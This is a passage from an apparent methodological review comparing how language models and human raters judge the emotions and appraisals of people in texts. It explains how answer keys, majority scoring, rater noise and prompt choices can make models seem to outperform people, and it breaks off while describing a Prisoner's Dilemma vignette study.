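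How much the choice of answer key matters depends on the appraisal being rated. Most people can tell from a sentence or two whether an event was pleasant, so all the sources agree and the choice hardly matters. Acceptance of the consequences is harder to judge. The item reads "I anticipated that I would easily live with the unavoidable consequences of the event." To answer it for someone else, a reader has to guess what that person foresaw and how resilient they felt, usually from about 20 words.

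Acceptance was the only appraisal on which GPT-4 agreed more with the author than with the average reader, but its agreement with both was so low that the difference means little. The readers also barely agreed with one another, so their average is no better as an answer key than the author's rating. Yet GPT-4 rated acceptance consistently. When Ruder and colleagues ran it five times on a sample of 108 events, its acceptance ratings correlated at .84 from one run to the next.

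Ruder and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with individual readers on all 1,200 events, using the authors' ratings as the key. The root mean square error was 1.45 points for GPT-4 and 1.57 for a typical reader, on a scale of only five points. GPT-4 was closer to the author than the typical reader was on all 21 appraisals. Tak and Gratch used a different statistic and found that the average of the five readers was closer than GPT-4 on 15 of the 21. Whether GPT-4 beats human readers on the same events can therefore depend on whether the readers' answers are taken individually or averaged.

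### Other comparisons with authors and speakers

Li and colleagues collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who labelled them using a list of 27 emotions and "neutral". Six other people then labelled each post. Three matched the author in age group, gender and race, and three differed in at least two of these. The researchers also collected labels from five models, all released before 2025: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

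Neither people nor models agreed closely with the authors' labels. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for full agreement, ranged from 0 to .45 across the emotions. The average F1 score was .40 for the models, .32 for people similar to the author and .28 for other people.

The models' advantage came from finding more of the authors' labels. The labels they chose were right about as often as the labels people chose. The voting may explain part of the advantage. A label counted only if most raters in a group chose it, and the models agreed with one another more than the people did, so their labels could reach a majority more easily.

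In this study, the people who wrote the posts chose the emotions they believed their posts expressed, which may differ from what they felt when writing them. Some posts were up to a year old. The writers were in effect rereading their own words, though with memories that no other reader had.

The gap is larger for speech recordings. El-Tawil and colleagues trained WavLM, a speech model, on observers' ratings of podcast clips. Its activation ratings for the MuSE recordings agreed with observers at .48 but with the speakers at .03. ModernBERT, a text model with the same training, agreed with observers at .64 on valence and with the speakers at .31. When given transcripts, gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, agreed with the speakers at .34 on valence and .04 on activation. Transcripts leave out tone of voice, which conveys much of a speaker's activation, but WavLM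 had the audio and did no better on activation.

Training models on writers' own labels may not solve this problem. *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (2021) describes a model trained on posts from Vent, a platform where writers tag their own emotions. Although the model learned from writers' tags, its F1 score was 35.9% higher when measured against readers' labels than against writers' labels. The researchers caution that readers may favour certain emotions, which could account for some of the difference. Still, a model that sees only the text may learn mainly the part of the writer's emotion that readers can also see.

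### Newer models against experiencers' reports

For CAREBench, Sun and colleagues took models through the same steps as the human observers and scored each step separately, with experiencers' reports as the key. These are their 2026 results for GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and human observers:

| Step | Measure | Human observers | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the appraisals | Share consistent with the experiencer's answer | .448 | .569 | .570 |
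| Explain the appraisals | Share chosen as the closest answer | .152 | .121 | .149 |
| Rate the appraisals | Error (lower is better) | .389 | .365 | .357 |
| Rate positive feeling | Error (lower is better) | .259 | .210 | .213 |
| Rate negative feeling | Error (lower is better) | .324 | .251 | .237 |
| Name positive emotions | F1, averaged over stories | .615 | .556 | .490 |
| Name negative emotions | F1, averaged over stories | .564 | .630 | .639 |

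Both models did better than the observers on every rating step and at naming negative emotions. The observers' figures are averages of individual performance, so the pooled answers of five observers might be harder to beat. In many of the stories, the writers also say how they felt because the interviewer asked, and a statement such as "I felt upset and frustrated" reveals part of the answer.

On some individual appraisals, the models did worse than observers. Claude's error was .500, against .442 for observers, on whether the situation related to the person's goals and plans. GPT-5.2's error was .451, against .402 for observers, on whether someone else was responsible.

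Two evaluators read 100 stories and compared each explanation with the experiencer's own. They judged the models' explanations consistent with it more often than the observers', but when choosing the closest explanation, they picked an observer's about as often as Claude's and more often than GPT-5.2's. Sun and colleagues think the models' fuller answers cover more of what the experiencer might have said, while observers' short answers work well when the situation is clear.

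In one story, a man and his wife relive a traumatic birth at a doctor's appointment and finally get a promising diagnosis. The man said things had gone pretty much as expected. Claude, answering for him, wrote that the tears had caught him off guard and that he had not expected to leave with hope. However, the evaluators preferred Claude's answer about the death of the friend's mother. It said that the death had not really hurt and that the frustrating part was being unable to visit.

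The evaluators often disagreed about these judgments, choosing the same closest answer only 22.2% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. We therefore can't conclude anything from the difference between Claude's .149 and the observers' .152. Even when the experiencer's own words are the answer key, someone still has to decide whether different words mean the same thing.

Naming positive emotions was the models' clearest weakness. When experiencers had reported feeling hopeful, observers noticed it 60% of the time, Claude 43% and GPT-5.2 32%. For inspiration, the figures were 40%, 28% and 19%. GPT-5.2 also missed gratitude more often than observers did, though Claude did not. Both models identified love in at least 77% of the cases where experiencers had reported it, compared with 55% for observers, but they also chose it more often than observers did when experiencers had not reported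 it.

Pooling the labels from all the stories before calculating F1 nearly closes the gap for both models, so the weakness is uneven. Sun and colleagues link it to certainty, control and responsibility, the appraisals that were hardest for models. Children also learn to reason about control and responsibility later than about whether an event is good or bad for someone.

### When the text leaves out the answer

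One post that Li and colleagues collected reads "Introducing Toki! :) He's a ringneck dove." Its author labelled it with love, excitement and optimism. A reader might guess the first two, but nothing in the post suggests optimism. Agreement with the authors' labels was highest on posts that named the feeling or contained phrases such as "thank you". Many of the worst mismatches were on Reddit comments, which readers saw without the rest of the discussion.

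Ruder and colleagues grouped the crowd-enVENT texts by length, in steps of 100 characters, and found that errors fell as the texts got longer, for both GPT-4 and human readers. The improvement levelled off at about 400 to 500 characters, and they recommend collecting descriptions of at least 500. But about 800 of the 1,200 texts were under 100 characters, so the longer groups were small. People who wrote more may also have chosen events that were easier to understand.

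A text's subject may matter as well as its length. El-Tawil and colleagues had gpt-oss-20B rate how personally significant each passage was to the speaker, from 1 to 5. In the MuSE recordings, the same model's valence ratings agreed with the speakers' own at .80 for the most significant passages and close to 0 for the least. The researchers think personal significance indicates when outsiders can judge a speaker's feelings.

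Another possible explanation is that people feel very good or very bad about significant events and fairly neutral about trivial ones. Agreement is easier to achieve when ratings are spread widely. The researchers found almost no correlation between significance and valence, but that does not rule out this explanation, because strong positive and strong negative feelings would cancel each other out.

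Sun and colleagues tested the question more directly by giving models the experiencer's own explanations of the five core appraisals along with the story. GPT-5.2's error on the appraisal ratings fell from .365 to .343, and Claude's from .357 to .338, so about 95% of the error remained. Details missing from the stories therefore probably account for only part of the error. The rest could come from the models' reasoning, from unreliable reports, or from people using the rating scale in different ways.

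An "I can't tell" option would help separate missing information from poor reasoning. Li and colleagues offered one to both people and models, labelled "unrecognizable". Readers in crowd-enVENT had to choose an emotion or "no emotion", even when the text could have fitted several emotions. Researchers could also ask experiencers which of the observers' and models' answers they would accept. The writer who remembered feeling guilt might then say that "shame" was also right.

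## What does agreement between a model and human raters show?

A model can match the usual human answer more often than most people do, even if it reasons about emotions no better than they do. The usual answer is a majority vote or an average, and individuals depart from it because they are careless, use the rating scale differently, or see the situation differently. A model that always gives the usual answer will outscore them in all three cases.

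### GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 against 567 people

Gandhi and colleagues gave their 1,280 questions to 567 people and to GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. They concluded that the models agreed with participants as much as participants agreed with each other, and sometimes more.

They scored each participant against the majority of the other participants, and each model against the majority of them all. These are some of the results for the questions without pictures:

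| Question | Stories about | Participants | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Goals and control | 63.97% | 62.31% (Claude) |
| Outcome | Goals and control | 91.67% | 80.88% (GPT-4) |
| Goal | Goals and control | 86.09% | 88.61% (GPT-4) |
| Control | Goals and control | 72.79% | 86.75% (Claude) |
| Outcome | Safety and expectation | 76.10% | 89.20% (Claude) |
| Safety | Safety and expectation | 70.31% | 60.93% (Claude) |

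Telling the models to reason step by step before answering raised their agreement with the majority by 6.9 percentage points on average. Adding a picture of the character's face raised their agreement on the emotion questions by 8.9 points. But in the stories about goals and control, it lowered Claude's score for inferring outcomes from 87.01% to 73.14%.

### Why the majority answer beats most people

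Suppose 20 people answer a set of questions with two options, A and B, and 15 of them choose A each time. Researchers give each person a point when their answer matches the majority of the other 19. That majority is always A, so 15 people score a point on each question and five do not, and the average person scores 75%. A model that always chooses A scores 100% just by giving the most common answer.

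The participants' average score measures how large the majorities were, while the model's score measures how often it chose the majority answer. On the outcome questions about safety and expectation, about 76% of people on average chose the majority answer, and Claude chose it on about 89% of the questions. This gap does not mean that Claude was better than people at working out what had happened.

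An average score also doesn't show who disagrees. Suppose a model always chooses the majority answer and scores 100%. If each person departs from the majority on a random quarter of the questions, nearly everyone scores about 75% and the model outscores them all. If the same quarter of people choose the minority answer every time, they score 0% and everyone else matches the model's 100%. The average human score is 75% in both cases, so researchers would need to publish each participant's score to tell the two cases apart.

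Claude's lead over a single person may be no larger than the benefit of asking a few people instead of one. If every outcome question had split people 76 to 24, and people had answered independently, the majority vote of three people would match the wider majority about 85% of the time, and the vote of five about 91%. Claude's 89% falls between the two. This is only a rough guide, because the real questions varied in difficulty.

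A model's score is easier to interpret when it is lower than the participants'. Claude chose the majority answer on only 61% of the safety questions, where guessing would give 50%. Scoring against the majority favours a consistent model, so the scoring method cannot explain Claude's low score. Claude must have read some of these situations differently from most people.

The size of the majority on each item matters too. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, had Claude 3 Sonnet judge whether one sentence followed from another, a task for which each item had five human labels. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

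| Items | Among people | Claude and the human majority |
|---|---|---|
| All items | .70 | .72 |
| All five people agreed (58% of items) | 1.00 | .83 |
| Fewer than four of the five agreed (16%) | .04 | .37 |

Claude appears to match people overall, but its usual answer differed from the human answer on 11% of the items where all the human raters agreed. This comparison puts the model at a disadvantage, because selecting unanimous items guarantees perfect human agreement, and a sixth person might sometimes have disagreed. Even so, the overall score doesn't show these errors. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for items with high and low human agreement, and researchers could do the same for vignettes.

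Comparing with a majority does not always raise agreement by much. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), people and models labelled the same texts using the same codebooks. Agreement between individual models and people rose by an average of .08 when the human majority replaced individual people, and by .07 when a majority vote of the models replaced individual models.

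### Averaging and rating errors

Ratings on a numerical scale work in a similar way. Let *T* be the reference rating for an event, such as the average that a very large group of people would give. Let *X* be one rater's answer and E[*X*] the average of the answers such a rater could give. The rater's error has two parts:

*X* − *T* = (*X* − E[*X*]) + (E[*X*] − *T*)

Squaring this produces a cross term, which averages out to zero and leaves:

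expected squared error = (E[*X*] − *T*)² + Var(*X*) = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the answers are from the reference on average, and variance is how much they scatter. Averaging *n* independent raters with the same bias and variance leaves the bias alone but divides the variance by *n*:

expected squared error of the average = bias² + variance / *n*

For example, suppose people rate Amy's control over the admission decision at 6 on average, on a scale from 1 to 11, with a standard deviation of 2. A randomly chosen person has no bias relative to this average, but an expected squared error of 2² = 4. A model that answers 7 every time has a bias of 1 and no variance, so its squared error is only 1. The average of four people's ratings has the same expected squared error as the model (4/4 = 1), and the average of five has a smaller one (4/5 = 0.8).

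Trott (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds*, measured how many people it took to outperform GPT-4 in this way. In one task, people and GPT-4 rated how positive or negative ambiguous words were in a given sense, such as "mean" in the sense of "nasty". GPT-4's ratings correlated at .75 with previously published averages, compared with .55 for a typical new participant. GPT-4 did better than about 80% of individual participants, but the average of 11 participants did better than GPT-4. In another task, judging how closely two uses of a word were related, it took only two participants to outperform GPT-4.

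The figure of 11 is uncertain. Each list of words had only about eight raters on average, so few lists can have had 11. When Trott used Pearson's correlation instead of Spearman's, which compares only rank order, no group of participants beat GPT-4. He had already removed inattentive participants, because poor human data gives a model an unfair advantage.

Averaging cannot remove an error that all the raters share. If every observer underestimates how upset someone was, the average of a thousand observers will too. The same applies to averaging one model's repeated answers, and perhaps to averaging answers from several models. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) describes a test of this on judgments of coherence, not emotion. GPT-5 was closer to the group's average than 29 of 36 people were. Averaging more people's ratings improved the result substantially, but averaging several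 models' ratings helped only a little, perhaps because the models made similar errors.

*What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from language models, cautions that a model does not necessarily outperform two experts just because it agrees with their average rating more closely than they agree with each other.

### How unreliable ratings limit a correlation

Noise in human ratings also limits how well a model can score. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the standard attenuation formula, which can be written for a model and a group of raters as:

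observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the model's ratings × reliability of the human ratings)

The true correlation is the one that error-free ratings would produce. Averaging more people makes the human ratings more reliable. The Spearman–Brown formula, which *Proof of Reliability Convergence to 1 at Rate of Spearman–Brown Formula* discusses in detail, gives the reliability of an average of *n* raters, *R*ₙ, from the reliability of one rater, *R*₁:

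*R*ₙ = *n* × *R*₁ / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *R*₁)

For the CoRE scenarios, *Too Categorical to be Human* reports a reliability of .441 with about 3.7 raters per scenario, averaged over the 17 appraisal dimensions. The results below are calculations from that reported figure, not findings of the study:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of one rater | .441 / (3.7 − 2.7 × .441) | about .18 |
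| Highest correlation to expect between a model and the averaged ratings | √.441 | about .66 |
| Correlation to expect between one person and the average of 3.7 others | √(.176 × .441) | about .28 |
| Raters needed for a reliability of .8 | 4 × (1 − .176) / .176 | about 19 |

A model could therefore predict the average view of all possible raters perfectly and still correlate at only about .66 with the ratings in CoRE, so a correlation well below 1 does not necessarily mean the model failed.

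A model can also easily outscore an individual person on data like these. Suppose a model always answers a given question the same way, and its true correlation with the average view is only .5. Its expected correlation with the CoRE ratings is .5 × .66, or about .33, compared with about .28 for a person. The model would exceed human agreement while accounting for only a quarter of the variation in the average view.

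These calculations apply the reported figure to every appraisal dimension, but some dimensions are probably more reliable than others. They also count every difference between raters as error, although many of those differences were stable. The CoRE researchers measured how each participant's ratings differed from other people's on each half of the scenarios, and the two sets of differences correlated at .66. The correlation hardly changed when they adjusted for each person's average rating and spread, so some of the differences counted as error reflect people consistently seeing events in their own way, not merely using the scale differently.

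Reliability also depends on what researchers average. When they split the CoRE participants into two groups and averaged each group's appraisals for each emotion, the two sets of averages correlated at .911. CoRE therefore supports conclusions about how people typically appraise guilt much better than conclusions about a single situation involving guilt.

Some researchers correct for unreliability by dividing the observed correlation by its ceiling, but the result can be very unstable when the data are noisy. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize* describes a simulation in which the true correlation was .80 and the corrected values ranged from .38 to 1.72, even though no true correlation can exceed 1. It is safer to report the observed correlation and the reliability next to any corrected value.

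A corrected correlation between a model's ratings and people's can also exceed the reliability of the human ratings without the model rating better than people do. The correction removes the effect of rater noise, while the reliability measures how much noise there is. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) reports a corrected correlation of .831 for ratings of emotional intensity in videos, and notes that this exceeds the estimated reliability of the human ratings.

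### High correlations with the wrong ratings

Imagine five events for which people rate the experiencer's control at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7. Three imaginary models rate the same events:

| Model | Ratings | Average difference | Correlation | Root mean square error | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates too high | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | +2 | 1.00 | 2.00 | .50 |
| Avoids the extremes | 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5, 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.71 | .80 |
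| Mixes up neighbouring events | 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 | 0 | .80 | 0.89 | .80 |

The model that mixes up neighbouring events has the lowest correlation with human ratings, while the model that rates too high has the largest error. The model that rates too high gives a 5 to an event that people rate 3. Since the midpoint is 4, its rating puts the person on the "in control" side of the scale, and the human rating puts her on the other side. The concordance correlation coefficient, which El-Tawil and colleagues used for speech, penalises both a constant offset and a narrower spread.

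Similar offsets occur when models choose emotion labels. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026), four models labelled Reddit comments from the GoEmotions dataset. The GPT, Claude and Llama models chose "disapproval" more often than people did, by 18, 16 and 27 percentage points respectively, while Qwen3-8B exceeded the human rate by only 2 points. The study reports these differences separately from the correlations for each emotion, and a model could rank the comments by disapproval exactly as people do while still choosing that label far too often.

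Instructions can change how a model uses a scale. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025) told models to use the full range of the scale, not just a few points. GPT-4o's average ratings of words and pictures mostly correlated with people's at about .9 for emotions such as happiness and fear. They averaged ratings across 20 runs of each model and across large groups of people, which removes most of the noise from both sets of ratings. The correlations show that GPT-4o and people ordered the items similarly, but not whether GPT-4o's ratings were too high or too spread out.

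Researchers can catch such differences by reporting the average signed difference and an error measure alongside the correlation, and by plotting the two sets of ratings against each other.

### Changing the prompt and repeating the question

Whether a model "exceeds" people can depend on a single sentence in the prompt. On questions about the character's goal, participants agreed with one another 86.09% of the time. When Gandhi and colleagues asked for an answer directly, GPT-4 scored 71.14%, Claude 69.39% and Gemini 74.00%. When they asked the models to think step by step, GPT-4 scored 88.61% and Claude 88.05%, both above the participants' agreement rate, while Gemini scored 79.73%, still below it.

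A researcher who tries several prompts and reports only the best gives the model extra chances that people do not get. One solution is to choose the prompt using one set of vignettes and report the score on another. The scoring method needs checking too, because a reworded prompt may lead to correct answers in a format that the scoring program does not recognise. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), three students checked answers that models had given to 12 versions of each prompt. Their majority verdicts agreed closely with those of the language model that did the scoring.

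Another check is to repeat the same question. Most models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Gandhi and colleagues set it to 0 for their main results, which makes answers as repeatable as possible. In *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026), gemini-3.1-flash-lite rated how pleasant and how arousing situations were for simulated characters. Its ratings hardly varied even at a temperature of 0.8, with standard deviations of .028 and .036. The study also tested two rewordings of the instructions, one plainer and one more formal, and versions with one part removed.

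When a model answers consistently across runs, one run is probably enough to learn its answer, but that answer may be consistently wrong. Twenty runs of one model also can't replace twenty people, because all the runs share the model's biases.

Stability can be a weakness if the new wording changes the meaning. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that rewording moral scenarios shifted people's ratings by an average of 2.20 points, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4 and 1.18 for Llama 3.1. For vignettes, researchers need some rewordings that should change the answer and some that should not.

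### Comparing like with like

A fairer comparison holds the model and the person to the same standard. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure for deciding whether a model can replace human annotators. It needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items, and works like this:

1. Set one annotator aside.
2. For each item, compare the model's answer and that annotator's answer with the answers of the remaining annotators.
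3. Count how often the model is at least as close to them as the annotator is, and how often the annotator is at least as close as the model. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the model's share is higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance for the lower cost of using a model. The suggested allowance is 0.1 for crowdworkers and 0.2 for experts.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

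Calderon and colleagues tried this on ten datasets with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, all released before 2025. In one dataset, annotators had assessed the emotional support that language models gave to queer teenagers. All six models judged sensitivity well but failed on four of the ten aspects. The researchers note that the difficult aspects often required more emotional intelligence or a better understanding of context.

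How the model used the rating scale also affected the results. When rating summaries with only the instructions, GPT-4o-mini beat none of the annotators. With four rated examples in the prompt, it beat 77% of them on average, although its correlation with human ratings rose only from .49 to .60. The researchers think the examples brought the spread of its scores closer to that of human scores.

The procedure still favours typical answers. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible model under their test gives the majority answer on every item, or the average if the answers are ratings. This is sensible for researchers who want one dependable label per item. But passing shows only that the model predicts other annotators' answers about as well as another annotator would, and a model could do that without reasoning about emotions as people do.

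The test also requires the same people to rate every item, but in CoRE each participant rated a random 30 of the 270 scenarios. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test to such data and compares groups of equal size. It repeatedly draws three human answers for each item, replaces one with the model's answer, and compares agreement before and after the replacement. By default, the model may increase disagreement by at most 10%. If people's alpha is .60, their disagreement is .40, so alpha may fall by at most .04 when the model's answers are included. The model passes if the data show with 95% confidence that the drop stays within this limit.

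Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 collections of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 cases (35%) with step-by-step prompts, and in 95 (47%) with the best prompt for each case. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 collections with at least one prompt, and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17. Every model passed at judging sentiment in restaurant reviews, but none passed on the Loneliness collection, where agreement among people (alpha) was .90 and fell to .61 or lower when a model replaced one person.

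Low human agreement makes a pass less meaningful. In simulations, even random answers sometimes passed when people's alpha was below .1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least .2. Some appraisal data would not meet this threshold, such as the crowd-enVENT readers' ratings of whether the writer could accept the consequences of an event. If we treat the reliability of a single rater as equivalent to alpha, the value of about .18 calculated above for CoRE is also slightly too low.

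Omar and colleagues could check their test against known answers on one collection of photographs. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. But a test based on human answers cannot detect a mistake that people and models share, so a model that misread the *Golden Balls* clips in the same way as most viewers could pass.

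## Do a model's ratings follow psychological theory?

A model can match human raters on each question separately and still give answers that do not fit together. For example, it might rate a traveller as furious about her lost luggage but rate the loss as fair and nobody's fault. Appraisal theory predicts which appraisals accompany which emotions, so researchers can compare a model's answers with one another as well as with people's.

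### The consistency check

The check takes three steps:

1. Ask the model to rate the character's appraisals and emotions for every vignette in a set.
2. For each emotion, fit a regression, an equation that predicts the emotion ratings from the appraisal ratings.
3. Fit the same equations to human ratings of the same vignettes, then compare the two sets of equations with each other and with theory.

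An equation for anger might look like this:

anger = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × unfairness + *b*₂ × others' responsibility + *b*₃ × own control + error

The coefficient *b*₂ is the change in predicted anger when others' responsibility goes up by one point and the other two appraisals stay the same. Appraisal theorists expect it to be positive. R² is the share of the variation in anger that the three appraisals together account for.

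Regression coefficients can mislead when appraisals overlap. In Tak and Gratch's analysis, people rated characters under more pressure as sadder (a correlation of .36), but the coefficient for pressure was −.12. Pressure tended to come with unpleasantness, which the regression had already accounted for. Overlap can also make two similar raters look different. The correlation between pleasantness and how positive the character felt was .963 for people and .955 for GPT-4, but the coefficients were .877 and .585. Comparing the correlations first is safer.

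Some studies use regression only to measure how closely models' ratings agree with people's. Hota, Zhang and Jokinen, in *Emotionally Aligned?*, compared emotion ratings from six models with human ratings of 11 stories designed around appraisal theory. R² was .60 to .68 for basic emotions such as joy and fear, and .18 to .61 for anxiety, despair, irritation and rage. They conclude that models do poorly on subtle negative emotions, but the typical error was smaller for those emotions (.02 to .03 on a scale from 0 to 1, against .08 to .09 for the basic ones). The human ratings of them probably just varied less, which lowers R². Neither R² nor the error shows whether a model's emotion ratings fit its appraisals.

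### Which associations to expect

Appraisal theorists disagree about details, so researchers need a common standard. Yeo and Ong's 2024 meta-analysis, *Associations between cognitive appraisals and emotions*, provides one by pooling results for 853 pairs of an appraisal and an emotion. Yeo and Ong, in *Supplementary Online Materials for Associations Between Cognitive Appraisals and Emotions*, list the average correlation for each pair and whether earlier theorists had predicted a link. Here are some of them:

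| Emotion | Appraisal | Average correlation | Predicted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | Someone else was responsible | .37 | Yes |
| Anger | The situation was fair | −.39 | Yes |
| Anger | The person understood what was happening | −.16 (not significant) | Yes |
| Anger | The situation was threatening | .37 | No |
| Guilt | The person was responsible | .41 | Yes |
| Guilt | Someone else was responsible | −.01 (not significant) | No |
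| Fear | The situation was threatening | .47 | Yes |
| Joy | The situation fitted the person's goals | .56 | Yes |

A model's ratings fit this standard if the correlations have the right signs and the links expected to be strong are stronger than those expected to be weak. The exact sizes of the correlations matter less. For example, the correlation between anger and other people's responsibility varied widely across studies (estimated standard deviation .24), so a value of .15 or .60 would not be unusual for people.

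Averaging also makes correlations larger. Pleasantness correlated with happiness at .96 in Tak and Gratch's human data, but with joy at .64 in the meta-analysis. The Skerry and Saxe stories that Tak and Gratch used also evoke sharply different emotions, which probably widened the gap.

*Too Categorical to be Human* applied the standard to its human raters. They often disagreed about individual scenarios, but their appraisals largely followed the expected directions and relative sizes. Noisy ratings can therefore meet the standard, so a model does not need to be unusually consistent to meet it.

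### GPT-4 and the 200 crafted stories

In their first study, Tak and Gratch had GPT-4 rate each of Skerry and Saxe's 200 stories eight times. It used the same scales as the human participants to rate 38 appraisals, six basic emotions, and how positive and how aroused the character felt. To reduce overlap among the appraisals, the researchers picked ten that together best distinguished the 20 intended emotions.

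GPT-4's average appraisals correlated with people's at between .528 and .945. Agreement was highest on pleasantness and lowest on whether the event behind the emotion had already happened, a question on which people also disagreed with one another. The regressions were similar too:

| Emotion | R², people | R², GPT-4 | Largest coefficient, people | Largest coefficient, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
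| Happiness | .938 | .923 | Pleasantness (.929) | Pleasantness (.881) |
| Fear | .732 | .756 | Risk (.533) | Risk (.555) |
| Anger | .765 | .593 | Pleasantness (−.677) | Pleasantness (−.482) |
| Sadness | .855 | .806 | Pleasantness (−.683) | Self-esteem (−.528) |
| Surprise | .511 | .550 | Expectedness (−.497) | Expectedness (−.456) |

The results for fear and surprise fit the theory well. Those for happiness and anger are less informative because they depend mostly on pleasantness, so a model that could only tell good situations from bad ones would produce much of the same pattern. The appraisal that should set anger apart from sadness is whether a person caused the event. Its coefficient for anger was only .147 in people's ratings and .228 in GPT-4's, but its coefficient for sadness had the opposite sign in both.

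However, GPT-4 rated characters as more surprised than people did. It also linked disgust to unexpected events, while people linked it to whether the consequences would last. Tak and Gratch consider these differences negligible compared with the similarities.

### Why GPT-4's ratings gave away the emotion

Tak and Gratch then trained a classifier to guess which of the 20 emotions a story was meant to evoke, using only the ten appraisal ratings. It was right 45.8% of the time with human ratings and 94.5% with GPT-4's. With all the appraisals, the figures were 56.6% and 99.7%.

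Skerry and Saxe's participants, who named the emotion directly, were right 65% of the time, so the human appraisal ratings seem to have lost information that readers had. The comparison therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 understood the stories twice as well as people did.

One likely reason is noise. Suppose guilt stories average 7 out of 10 on "this was my own fault" and shame stories average 5, and a classifier calls everything above 6 guilt. If ratings scatter around those averages in a bell curve, the results depend heavily on how wide the scatter is:

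| Source of the rating | Standard deviation | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 2 | 69% |
| Average of eight people | 0.71 | 92% |
| A consistent model | 0.5 | 98% |

All three distinguish guilt from shame in exactly the same way. Tak and Gratch similarly describe GPT-4 as essentially a single rater with some random noise. A fairer comparison would classify the stories using the average of several people's ratings.

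The eight repeats could have helped GPT-4 further. The classifier could have recognised individual stories unless the researchers kept all eight sets of ratings for each story together when they split the data into training and test sets. Ratings of one story by eight different people would have helped the classifier far less.

GPT-4 also used the ends of the scales more than people did, which makes the profiles of different emotions more distinct. In the extreme case, a rater could recognise the intended emotion and give its textbook profile every time. The classifier would then almost always be right, even though the ratings would contain no information specific to Caitlin's luggage or Naomi's job. A high classification score can therefore come from stereotyped answers as easily as from insight.

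Newer models show a similar gap. In CoRE, a classifier trained on appraisals identified the emotion with an F1 of .26 for people and .63 to .80 for eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. CoRE reports that its results held after allowing for noise in the human ratings, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

### Stressful events that unfold over time

A stricter check is whether a model's appraisals change when the situation does. Yongsatianchot, Ghanad Torshizi and Marsella (2023) tested this in *Investigating Large Language Models' Perception of Emotion Using Appraisal Theory* with the Stress and Coping Process Questionnaire, a clinical instrument with 18 short stories. Each story has three episodes, and the reader answers questions after each episode.

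Nine of the stories involve loss or failure. In one, a close friend moves away, stops getting in touch, and the friendship fades. The other nine mostly involve conflict or criticism. In one, a colleague says you don't pull your weight, another hints that you have no real interest in the work, and you finally manage to explain yourself. In earlier research, 100 adults felt more in control in the conflict stories than in the loss stories, and thought the conflicts were more likely to change by themselves. Their ratings of control and of likelihood of change both dropped from the first episode to the second.

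The researchers gave the stories to three OpenAI models: text-davinci-003, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and GPT-4. All three rated happy endings as less distressing than unhappy ones, and many of their other answers also changed over time as people's did. They were worse at distinguishing the two kinds of story:

- **text-davinci-003** gave lower ratings of control over time and separated conflicts from losses, but always rated the chance of the situation changing by itself at zero.
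- **ChatGPT** lowered its ratings of that chance only for losses.
- **GPT-4** gave lower ratings of control over time but rated conflicts and losses about the same. It lowered its ratings of the chance of change only for conflicts.

Readers can tell from the text alone that things are getting worse. But they can see that conflicts are easier to control only if they know that one can talk to an annoyed colleague, whereas one can do little about a friend who has moved away. The researchers suspect that people drew on such experience and that the models could not infer it from a few sentences.

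The wording of the prompt also affected the ratings. Yongsatianchot and colleagues tried eight versions with each model. When GPT-4 answered all the questions at once, its ratings of control in conflicts rose over time instead of falling. It rated control higher for conflicts than for losses throughout in only one version, and no version gave the expected pattern for both appraisals.

All three models also rated control lower than people did. Tak (2025), in *Investigating Emotional Reasoning and Appraisal Bias in LLMs*, describes a related problem in GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0. They predicted emotions such as joy and anger well from 5,636 people's accounts of their own experiences, but their predictions of control and power were close to random. In a second test, both models appraised events as an agreeable, emotionally competent person who feels powerless would. Missing information may explain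 some of the errors on the personal accounts, but not a consistent bias towards powerlessness.

### Fairness and blame in a Prisoner's Dilemma

Yeo and Jaidka (2025), in *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal*, tested whether models use appraisals that the text states outright. In one of their vignettes, two game show contestants, John and Bill, promise each other to split $10,000. Each then secretly chooses to split or steal, as in *Golden Balls*. Two other settings have the same structure, one about rival companies and one about a couple deciding whether to commit. The researchers varied three things:

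- **Outcome:** both cooperate, both defect, or only one of them cooperates (four combinations).
- **Fairness:** John thinks the outcome is fair, thinks it is unfair, or the text does not mention it.
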